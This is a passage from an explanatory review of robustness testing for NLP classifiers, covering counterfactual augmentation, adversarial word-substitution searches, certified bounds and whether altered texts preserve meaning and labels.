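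For natural language inference, the researchers added 1,574 Polyjuice counterfactuals to 20,000 ordinary training examples. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7% on one challenge set and from 86.4% to 89.1% on another. With human-written counterfactuals, accuracy reached 55.8% and 89.4%. On the remaining test sets, Polyjuice's examples raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points. In a pilot study, randomly chosen Polyjuice sentences helped no more than ordinary data on this task, so the researchers directed the edits at specific patterns such as prepositions.

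*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why counterfactuals can also do harm. If people always reverse an answer by changing the verb and leave the numbers alone, the same numbers appear with both answers, and a model may learn that numbers don't matter.

Joshi and He worked this out for a linear model with two groups of useful features, whose strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ add up to 1. Misleading features are equally strong in the training data but useless in the test. If the counterfactuals change only the first group, the model ends up with a larger error than it would have without them whenever

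$$s_1 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

Under these assumptions, editing half of the useful information is worse than editing none of it. Joshi and He found a similar effect in a RoBERTa model trained on 1,400 inference examples, half of them source texts and half human-written counterfactuals of one type, classified by Polyjuice's codes. The table shows accuracy on three types of test.

| Training data | Insert (%) | Lexical (%) | Negation (%) |
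|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Counterfactuals with insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Counterfactuals with replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Each type of counterfactual improved performance on the matching type of test but hurt it on the others shown here. Mixing more types improved accuracy on unfamiliar text, even with the same number of examples. But counterfactuals worked better than ordinary examples only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. The counterfactuals also strengthened the false link between negation and contradiction, and accuracy on a test designed to expose that link fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

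These findings are consistent with the gains from Polyjuice, which came from mixing varied edits into a larger amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest generating diverse edits automatically and having people label them, as Wu and colleagues did. Too many counterfactuals can still lower accuracy, as Wu and colleagues saw on Amazon book reviews when counterfactuals made up a large share of the training data.

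Recent results are also mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used large language models to write counterfactuals in several languages. Training on them generally made models more robust in topic classification. In natural language inference, it made models less robust in English, although training on several languages at once helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested models that judge the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service. Training with counterfactuals from a simple prompt raised the score on counterfactual tests from 62.8% to 68.7%, and a method that also validates them raised it to 74.6%. The validated examples raised accuracy on ordinary tests by only 1.2 points, so most of the benefit was on counterfactual text.

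### What do larger language models improve?

Polyjuice needs sentence pairs for training, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that such pairs do not exist for every classification problem. A tester can instead describe the desired change in a prompt to a large language model, without this training.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on a task that the control codes do not cover. They took 200 non-toxic online comments that referred to Islam and tried to remove the reference without otherwise changing the message. If a toxicity classifier scores the two versions very differently, it may have learned to associate the religion with abuse.

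They compared Polyjuice with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and with two rules, one that deleted words on a list and one that replaced them with Christian equivalents. Polyjuice and LaMDA each had up to 16 attempts per comment, and an automatic filter chose one. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Reference removed (%) | Good counterfactual overall (%) |
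|---|---|---|
| Delete listed words | 87.6 | 33.0 |
| Replace listed words | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA | 71.1 | 62.3 |

Polyjuice failed mainly because it left the reference in place, even though half of its attempts had blanks in place of the listed words. In one comment it changed "Muslim" to "islandic". Its codes can be used to request a replacement, but not to exclude a topic from the new text.

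The word list did best on this topic, but it did no better than LaMDA on comments about Jewish, transgender or gay people. Its good counterfactuals also revealed less about the classifier, lowering the toxicity score by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for LaMDA's. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat all references to religion as similarly toxic, in which case replacing one religion with another would hide the problem.

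Later comparisons also favor prompting, with some exceptions. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that Polyjuice often changed a classifier's prediction but strayed too far from the source text. Llama 2 models also had trouble staying close to the source. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) found that prompted models sometimes beat Polyjuice at changing the prediction and at making few edits to do it.

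Larger models still do not reliably change a text's correct label when prompted to do so. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two prompting methods to have five Qwen and Llama models rewrite texts so that the correct label would change. They recruited 90 native English speakers to label the results. Depending on the model and method, the label had changed in 42–73% of the film reviews and 62–87% of the news stories.

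For inference, the reported rate was 100% for every model and method. This uniformity is surprising because the participants agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), and each figure is based on just 45 texts.

The same study tested whether other language models could replace the human labelers. Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in how often they judged that a label had changed. They usually counted too many changes in film reviews and too few in inference pairs. Models fine-tuned on the task were among the least reliable judges, despite their high accuracy on ordinary examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels. They tested only open models, so stronger closed models might do better.

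### When does Polyjuice become a failure search?

Polyjuice generates sentences without using the target model, so a tester can label them once and use them on many models. This makes it suitable for average-case tests, but the mean score depends on the mix of control codes, which specify the type of change. Lexical changes make up 24% of Polyjuice's training pairs and quantifier changes 2%. These shares reflect the available datasets rather than real-world frequencies, so separate scores for each code are more informative than the mean.

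A tester can use Polyjuice as part of a search by keeping or discarding its sentences based on the target model's answers. Wu and colleagues did this in a study of explanations. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, then kept Polyjuice sentences on which the model's behavior contradicted those estimates. In one pair of questions about helping a depressed friend, "friend" seemed unimportant, but replacing it with "woman" changed the model's answer.

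Thirteen graduate students studied the SHAP scores and tried their own edits, then predicted the model's answers to new edits. They were wrong on 45% of the selected Polyjuice sentences, barely better than guessing. The sentences revealed behavior that the students had missed, but the selection makes that behavior look more common than it is. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, also question how well such examples reflect the target model, which only filters sentences that another model wrote.

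*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) involves the target model more closely. A large language model rewrites a text, and the target model classifies the result. If the prediction is not the desired label, the language model receives feedback, such as the target model's confidence or the words that influenced it most, and tries again. This repeats until the target model predicts the desired label or the attempts run out.

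With Qwen3-32B as the generator, a single prompt changed a BERT classifier's prediction on 16.4% of news stories. Repeated attempts with combined feedback changed it on 97.5%, but the average similarity to the source fell from 0.86 to 0.47. Many of the new predictions may be correct, because a heavily rewritten sports story may now be a business story. A search for changed predictions also misses sentences such as "It is great for no one", where a classifier wrongly keeps its original prediction. To find both kinds of failure, the tester needs the correct label for each candidate before deciding which ones to keep.

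## How close does a search come to the true worst case?

A failure search returns the most damaging text it has tried, but untried texts may be worse. The gap between its result and the true worst case depends on how many candidates there are and how the search moves among them.

### Counting the candidates

If a sentence has eight words that can change, each with four possible forms including the original, those forms can be combined freely to make 4⁸ = 65,536 versions of the sentence. A single greedy pass like the one in Morpheus tries the three other forms of each word, so it runs the model on at most 24 altered sentences.

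A text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) note in *Searching for a Search Method*. Checking them all soon becomes impractical. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word in a film review, and the median review had 10³¹ possible versions.

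Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the most damaging combination of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case without the amount of computation increasing extremely fast as texts get longer.

### How a greedy search misses a failure

Suppose a text allows two changes, A and B, and the model's loss is as follows. The numbers are invented.

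| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 |
| Change A only | 0.15 |
| Change B only | 0.1 |
| Both changes | 2.0 |

Suppose two word changes, A and B, each lower the model's loss on their own but raise it together. Morpheus tries A, finds that the loss has fallen and restores the original word. It then does the same with B. A second pass in the opposite order has the same result, so Morpheus never tries both changes together and reports no damage.

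Greedy search does have a guarantee if the damage shows diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let $f(S)$ be the highest value the search could reach by changing only words in the set $S$. Submodularity requires, among other things, that

$$f(\{A\}) + f(\{B\}) \ge f(\{A,B\}) + f(\varnothing).$$

In the example, $f(\{A\})$ and $f(\{B\})$ are both 0.2, because the search may keep the original word. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 2.2, so the condition fails. When the condition holds, a greedy search that compares all the words at each step reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

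Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for two simplified networks, neither of which resembles BERT or a current language model. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers the probability of a wrong label, not whether the model chooses that label. If the best combination would raise that probability to 0.7, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.44, at which a model choosing between two labels would still be right.

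### What do more thorough searches find?

Other methods try more combinations. A beam search keeps the best few altered texts at each step instead of one. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested keeps them even if they do less damage than the original, so it would find the pair of changes in the example above. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, combines pairs of them and makes further random changes. Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but steers each text towards the most damaging ones found so far. An exhaustive search tries every combination of changes.

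| Search | Altered versions tried for the eight-word sentence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one pass | At most 24 | None in general |
| Genetic, 60 texts for 20 rounds | Up to about 3,600 | None |
| Exhaustive | 65,535 | Finds the worst candidate |

Yoo and colleagues compared the incomplete methods on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. They took substitute words from word embeddings, the dictionary database WordNet and HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning. Each source had its own filters. The table shows attack success rates in per cent and, in the last column, the average number of queries per successful attack.

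| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | Queries (WordNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, most important words first | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 | 238 |
| Greedy, comparing all words at each step | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 | 1,480 |
| Beam, keeping 8 texts | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 28,971 |

With WordNet substitutes, particle swarm search had a success rate on the reviews 20.6 percentage points higher than the fastest greedy search. The greedy search, which ranks words much as BERT-Attack does, therefore missed an existing failure on at least a fifth of the reviews. Nobody knows how many failures the particle swarm search missed. The genetic search used over five times as many queries as the second greedy search and did slightly worse, so more queries don't always help.

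The gap between greedy and beam search is smaller for short texts. With WordNet substitutes, the fastest greedy search succeeded on 46.7% of SNLI sentence pairs and the beam search on 52.6%.

A tester has to try every candidate to measure the gap to the true worst case, which is possible for short texts with few changes. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this for sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, allowing only one possible wrong key for each letter. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. The largest set for any sentence had 1,436,026 versions.

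The table compares the exhaustive search with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose changes. It gives the accuracy of a small network after three kinds of training.

| Training | Unaltered (%) | HotFlip attack (%) | Every candidate tried (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typing errors | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With HotFlip's examples | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |

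The attack was most misleading for the model trained on its examples. That model seemed to lose almost no accuracy, but for about three quarters of the sentences, it failed on at least one altered version. In the "million times" sentence, HotFlip missed a one-key typo, "sern" for "seen", that changed a model's prediction.

The repaired SpanBERT's high score in the Morpheus experiment may overstate its robustness. Tan and colleagues used Morpheus both to choose the training frequencies and to test the result, so a different search might find failures that Morpheus missed.

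Synonym substitution produced far fewer versions of each sentence, at most 5,136. On this test, the model trained on HotFlip's examples scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under exhaustive search, so the attack came close to the worst case.

### Upper bound or lower bound?

If an incomplete search finds no failure for a text, the text counts as a success for the model, even though the search may have missed one. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

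Tan and colleagues describe the result of a worst-case test as a lower bound on performance. That is correct if the tester runs the model on every candidate text and takes the lowest score. But their general test samples the candidates, so its minimum is a lower bound only for the sampled texts. A greedy search doesn't give a lower bound for the full set either.

Suppose a regulator requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 80%. A system fails if an attack using valid texts lowers its accuracy to 70%. If the attack lowers it only to 85%, a better search might still lower it below 80%.

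### Certificates

To prove that a system passes, a tester needs a limit on how bad the worst case can be. Interval bound propagation provides one by calculating a range that contains the model's output for every allowed combination of words.

1. For each word in the text, look up the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the word and its allowed substitutes.
2. For each position in these vectors, record the lowest and highest number.
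3. Pass these ranges through the network, calculating the lowest and highest value that each unit in each layer could take.
4. Certify the text if the correct label wins even with the least favourable values in the final ranges.

In an invented example, a classifier takes one word as input, represented by two numbers. It doubles the first number, subtracts three times the second, and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero.

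| Word | First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| good | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

The classifier answers "positive" for all three words, but the method can't certify it. The lowest result, −0.1, comes from combining the first number for "fine" with the second for "good", and no word has both. A text without a certificate may therefore still be safe. The certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound, and the three quantities stand in this order:

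$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true worst-case accuracy} \le \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

Jia and colleagues reduced the looseness by training models to keep the ranges narrow. They report both bounds for a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, using a genetic search as the attack.

| Training | Certified accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
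| With random substitutions | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 75.0 |

The last model's true worst-case accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, although there are too many versions to try them all. For the model trained with random substitutions, it could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

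The guarantee came with a drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81%, and it covers only the listed substitutes. Jia and colleagues considered a simpler guarantee, in which the model treats a word and all its neighbours as the same word. Each neighbour must then also be grouped with its own neighbours, and this put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

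Interval bounds have not carried over well to larger models. Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen with more layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirms this for BERT, listing no usable result because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that the method does not apply to models that split words into pieces, as most language models do. The calculation also requires the model's parameters, which an outside tester does not have.

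Researchers have since turned to other kinds of certificate, including those based on smoothing, in which the system answers many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. If the combined answer wins by a wide enough margin, a limited number of word changes cannot overturn it. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a form of smoothing to certify ChatGPT-3.5, a much larger model than BERT but already old by then. It needed 1,000 altered copies of each text, or two million for a test set of 2,000 texts. A smoothing certificate applies to the combined answer, so it provides little information about a product that runs the model once per question.

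Work on bounds for word substitution continues in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026).

### The effect of candidate numbers and query budgets

Even an exact worst-case score can fall as the tester adds candidates. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each candidate, then $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of texts have at least one failure among 20 candidates. Real failures are rarely independent. At the other extreme, if the model fails on every candidate for 5% of the texts and on none for the rest, worst-case accuracy stays at 95% however many candidates the tester adds. The tester can therefore report the score at several list sizes to show whether failures are spread across many texts or concentrated in a few.

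The source and filtering of candidate substitutes also matter. In the Yelp experiment, the second greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews with substitutes from embeddings and 93.2% with those from HowNet. This difference is far larger than any between search methods using the same source. Yoo and colleagues criticize papers for often changing the search and the filters together. TextFooler, for example, was compared with an earlier genetic attack that used a different filter.

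The ranking of search methods also changes with the query budget. On reviews, greedy searches that first rank the words do well within a small budget, but slower methods overtake them when more queries are available. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same candidate sets and query budget. BERT-Attack does use fewer queries than TextFooler, but this doesn't show that its search is better, because the two attacks draw on different candidates.

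### Does the choice of word matter, or just the change?

A model may do badly under attack simply because the attack changed many words. *How Perturbations Propagate* separates this effect from the effect of the attack's choice of replacements, using 300 Wikipedia texts. Its attack picks positions at random, uses gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The control puts random items from the model's vocabulary at the same positions.

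The table shows the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) for three of the six models. The percentages are the maximum share of tokens the attack could replace.

| Model | Random, 5% | Attack, 5% | Random, 30% | Attack, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

The attack did more damage than the control for all six models at both rates, so the choice of replacement matters. But random changes alone accounted for most of the damage. For GPT-2, whose loss on unaltered text was 3.92, random changes at the 30% rate caused about 65% of the increase that the attack caused. In the Morpheus experiment on question answering, random endings caused less than a third of the attack's damage. The results probably differ because a random vocabulary item usually turns the sentence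 into nonsense, while a wrong ending usually leaves it readable.

A good language model should assign nonsense a low probability, so a high loss also does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. The study also measured how much the texts that a model generates from the clean and altered inputs differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-2 at the 30% rate, the difference was 0.57 for random changes and 0.64 for the attack, a much smaller gap than in loss.

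The attack does not find the true worst case either. It does not look for the most vulnerable positions, and its strength depends on the length of the shortlist. GPT-2's loss was 8.91 with one replacement on the shortlist and 11.65 with 100. The largest model in the study has about 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger systems now in use.

### Should robustness mean typical or worst-case behaviour?

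In *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, Yu, Khan and Xu (2022) argue that language researchers should stop defining robustness by the worst case. They object that such cases are rare, especially when a program constructs them. A system that performs steadily on a million cases and fails badly on one gets a worse minimum score than a system that is erratic throughout, although most users would prefer the first. Yu and colleagues accept that the worst case can matter in fields such as astronautics, but think it is usually the wrong standard for language.

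They propose measuring consistency instead. Let $X$ be a system's accuracy on a test set, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across test sets. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often $X$ can be at least $\epsilon$ away from the mean:

$$\Pr(|X-\mu| \ge \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The score, $\gamma$, is the actual probability divided by this limit. A value near 0 means large deviations are much rarer than they could be. In a trial with four English–French translation systems, the measures agreed with human judgements of which system was more consistent for five of the six pairs. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

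Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently terrible system counts as robust under their definition, so users of the measure must also look at the mean. Even together, the measure and the mean can hide a serious failure. Suppose a system scores 90% on 99 test sets and 20% on one. The mean is 89.3% and the standard deviation is about 7 points. For $\epsilon = 10$ points, the limit is 0.485 and the actual probability is 0.01, so $\gamma$ is about 0.02, close to the best possible value. If the hundredth test set contains one dialect group's writing, the system fails that group most of the time.

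The argument against worst-case tests is therefore strongest when rare failures affect users at random, and much weaker when they repeatedly affect the same group, which is the main concern of Tan and colleagues. They also cite single errors with grave consequences, such as the mistranslation of an innocuous social media post that led to the arrest of a member of a minority. They compare worst-case tests to boundary value testing in software engineering, where testers try the most extreme inputs that a program should handle.

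Rare errors also add up in a widely used system. If a service translates ten million posts a day and makes a dangerous error in one of every million, it makes ten such errors daily. A search can find an example of the error, but only data on real usage can show how often it occurs. Even if the error is rare in normal use, that offers little protection against malicious users, who can submit a damaging text as often as they like once they have found it.

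## Do the altered texts keep their meaning and their correct answer?

A search may return a text whose correct answer has changed, so the target model can seem wrong only because its output is compared with the old answer. Even a few such texts can distort a worst-case score, because a search for changes in the model's output tends to select them.

Suppose a generator alters positive and negative reviews, and the correct label stays the same in 90% of cases and reverses in 10%. A classifier that errs on 5% of all texts will give 95% of the reversed reviews their new, correct label, but the test will mark these answers wrong because it uses the original labels. The table compares this classifier with a better one, using invented numbers.

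| | Classifier with 5% errors | Classifier with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on valid texts, as share of all texts | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| False failures on reversed texts | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| Total reported failures | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| Share of reported failures that are false | 68% | 92% |

As a model improves, a larger share of its reported failures are mistakes in the test. A search makes this worse because it tries many altered versions of each review. If each version independently has a 10% chance of reversing the correct answer, about 65% of reviews will have at least one reversed version among ten candidates.

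Discarding the invalid texts afterwards only partly solves the problem, because most attacks stop at the first text that changes the system's answer. If that text is invalid, the attack may have missed a valid one that it would have found by continuing.

### Four requirements

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) distinguish four requirements for an altered text, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

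| Requirement | A change that violates it | Does a reliability test need it? | Does a hidden attack need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "a winter's day" | Yes, where the answer depends on it | Usually |
| Correct grammar | "Shall I compares thee" | Only if the users write correctly | If readers expect it |
| Overlap with the original | "a 5umm3r's day", with other words scrambled too | As an optional limit | As an optional limit |
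| No sign of tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" | No | If it must deceive a reader |

Meaning matters to a reliability test because it usually determines the correct answer, but an edit can change one without changing the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a system that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer. Conversely, "It is fine for toddlers" differs in meaning from "It is great for kids", but both express positive sentiment.

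Testing how a system handles learners' English needs ungrammatical sentences, so a grammar requirement would remove most of what Morpheus produces. But someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. An overlap requirement limits how many characters or words may change, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It does little to keep the correct answer the same, since adding "not" is a very small edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

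Signs of tampering matter only when an attacker has to deceive a person. Some attackers don't have to, because people who download an illegal copy of a document may know that someone has altered it and not care. In a reliability test, it matters instead whether real users write such texts.

### What happened when the rules became stricter?

Morris and colleagues checked two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. They used TextFooler on BERT classifiers and GeneticAttack, an earlier method with a genetic search, on an LSTM.

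For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and had ten people compare each one with its original. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The researchers warn that asking whether two texts are "similar" gives higher ratings, since people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words.

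LanguageTool, a program used instead of raters to check grammar, found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. People rarely make some of these errors. For example, "to" followed by the wrong verb form, as in "want to knew", appeared twice in the 3,115 originals and 123 times in the altered versions.

The researchers also mixed film-review sentences altered by TextFooler with real ones and asked people to tell them apart. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 43% of the altered sentences as real.

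The team then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but applies stricter rules. It raises the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejects changes that add an error LanguageTool can detect. The team based both similarity thresholds on surveys, choosing levels at which people agreed that the meaning was the same.

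| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, TFAdjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The choice of search had much less effect. In a separate run on the film-review sentences, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic one raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the loose rules and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones.

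Strict thresholds also remove acceptable changes, so the fall does not mean that more than 70% of TextFooler's texts were invalid. TextFooler changed a classifier's answer by replacing "passable" with "presentable" in the phrase "passable date film". Many readers would accept that swap, but TFAdjusted found no permitted change that worked on this review. On another review, which advised skipping the film and buying the soundtrack, TFAdjusted caused a failure by changing "film" to "films", a change Morpheus could also have made.

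### Why can a similarity score accept an opposite?

TextFooler and BERT-Attack both check sentence similarity with an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A simplified encoder shows how the score can mislead. Suppose it adds up one vector per word, and that the vectors of different words have the same length and are at right angles to one another. If a sentence has $n$ different words and an attack replaces $k$ of them with new ones, the similarity is

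$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{n-k}{n} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

In this example, replacing one word in a 20-word review gives a cosine similarity of 0.95, whether the new word is a synonym or an opposite. TextFooler's threshold is well below that, equivalent to a cosine of 0.878. In a 50-word text, one replacement would meet even the 0.98 threshold. Real encoders are more sophisticated, but opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be closer than in this example.

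TextFooler sometimes changes a text's meaning. In one review it replaced "impossible" with "conceivable", and in another it turned "beautifully articulated portrayals" into "terribly jointed portrayals".

Comparing individual words gives better protection than comparing whole sentences. When Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's sentence check, its success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 22.9%. When they removed the word check instead, it rose to 74.6%, even with the strict sentence threshold in place.

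Jens Hauser and colleagues point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler uses the encoder to compare each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original and kept the thresholds the same, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

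### Does a changed meaning imply a changed label?

Hauser and colleagues also had people judge individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks, shown with a little of the surrounding text. Ten raters scored each swap from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average score was above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an altered text counted as valid only if all its swaps were valid.

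The researchers did not have people rate whole altered texts. They estimated the share of valid ones from

$$V = \sum_i p_i q^i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of altered texts with $i$ swaps and $q$ is the share of swaps that are valid. For TextFooler, $q$ was 24%. A text with one swap then has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Across the four attacks, the estimate was that 96–99% of successful texts did not preserve the meaning. The formula treats swaps as independent, which they are not, although the researchers expect this to make the estimate too generous to the attacks.

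In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine attacks. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

The two studies have four attacks in common. One of them, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet.

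| Attack | Single swaps that preserve meaning (%) | Estimated texts with only such swaps (%) | Texts that readers gave the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | about 4 | 85.9 |
| PWWS | 13 | slightly under 4 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | under 2 | 71.1 |
| BAE | 3 | about 1 | 55.4 |

The last two columns differ so much mainly because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive. The readers' labels are the better guide for a sentiment test, but the ratings of single swaps are more relevant for inference or question answering, where one word can decide the answer.

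Dyrmishi and colleagues report that human readers put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. The difference is about 18 points for BERT-Attack, compared with the 6 points that the BERT-Attack paper reported on longer IMDB reviews. BAE and CLARE did much worse. Readers agreed with the original labels for only 55.4% of the texts altered by each method, which is little better than chance.

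The study found no link between the number of changed words and whether readers kept the original label. Limiting the number of edits may therefore do little to keep the answer correct. The researchers showed readers equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, so the study's averages may differ from those for an attack's normal output.

Some changed predictions may also be partly reasonable, because BERT-Attack often replaced evidence for the correct label with evidence for another. Hauser and colleagues checked which topic each removed or inserted word was most typical of in the AG news stories. That topic matched the story's correct label for 66% of the words the attack removed, but for only 23% of the words it inserted.

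### How did AdvGLUE select its test texts?

Benchmark builders can have people check the altered texts before using them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They filtered the output of the automatic attacks in four steps.

1. Generate altered texts that fool one of three models, based on BERT and RoBERTa, and keep those that also fool the other two.
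2. Remove texts in which a word-level attack changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, keep the versions with the highest similarity scores.
3. Show each remaining text to five raters who have passed a training test, and keep it only if at least four agree on the answer.
4. Remove the text if their answer differs from the original label.

After this filtering, the success rate was below 11% for every attack on every task. The highest rate was 10.45%, for a sentence-rewriting attack on the sentiment task. BERT-Attack's rate fell from 39.8% to 4.0% on the sentiment task and from 65.0% to 2.6% on MNLI.

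The first two steps removed most of the texts before any rater saw them, so these low rates do not measure validity. The paper says about 90% of the generated texts change the meaning or mislead human readers, but its breakdown of the filtering does not support a figure that high. The table gives the raters' share, calculated from that breakdown. TextBugger is an attack that inserts typos such as "fo01ish".

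| Task and attack | Successful texts that reached the raters (%) | Of these, texts the raters kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, TextFooler | 25 | 37 |
| Sentiment, BERT-Attack | 21 | 48 |
| Sentiment, TextBugger | 13 | 78 |
| MNLI, TextFooler | 11 | 22 |
| MNLI, BERT-Attack | 20 | 20 |
| MNLI, TextBugger | 20 | 65 |

Typos were much safer than word replacements on both tasks. The word replacements did worst on MNLI, where small changes in meaning matter more.

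However, requiring at least four out of five raters to agree on the right answer is strict. Qualified raters were right about unaltered MNLI pairs only 80.4% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, only about 75% of unaltered pairs would pass. BERT-Attack's 20% is still far below that level.

The first step may also have made the remaining texts less valid, because a text whose correct answer has changed is likely to change all three models' predictions.

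Human checking does not guarantee natural wording either. A question in one published AdvGLUE example is about which people "have infected your life the most", where the original had "influenced".

### Is "many rooms" different from "some rooms"?

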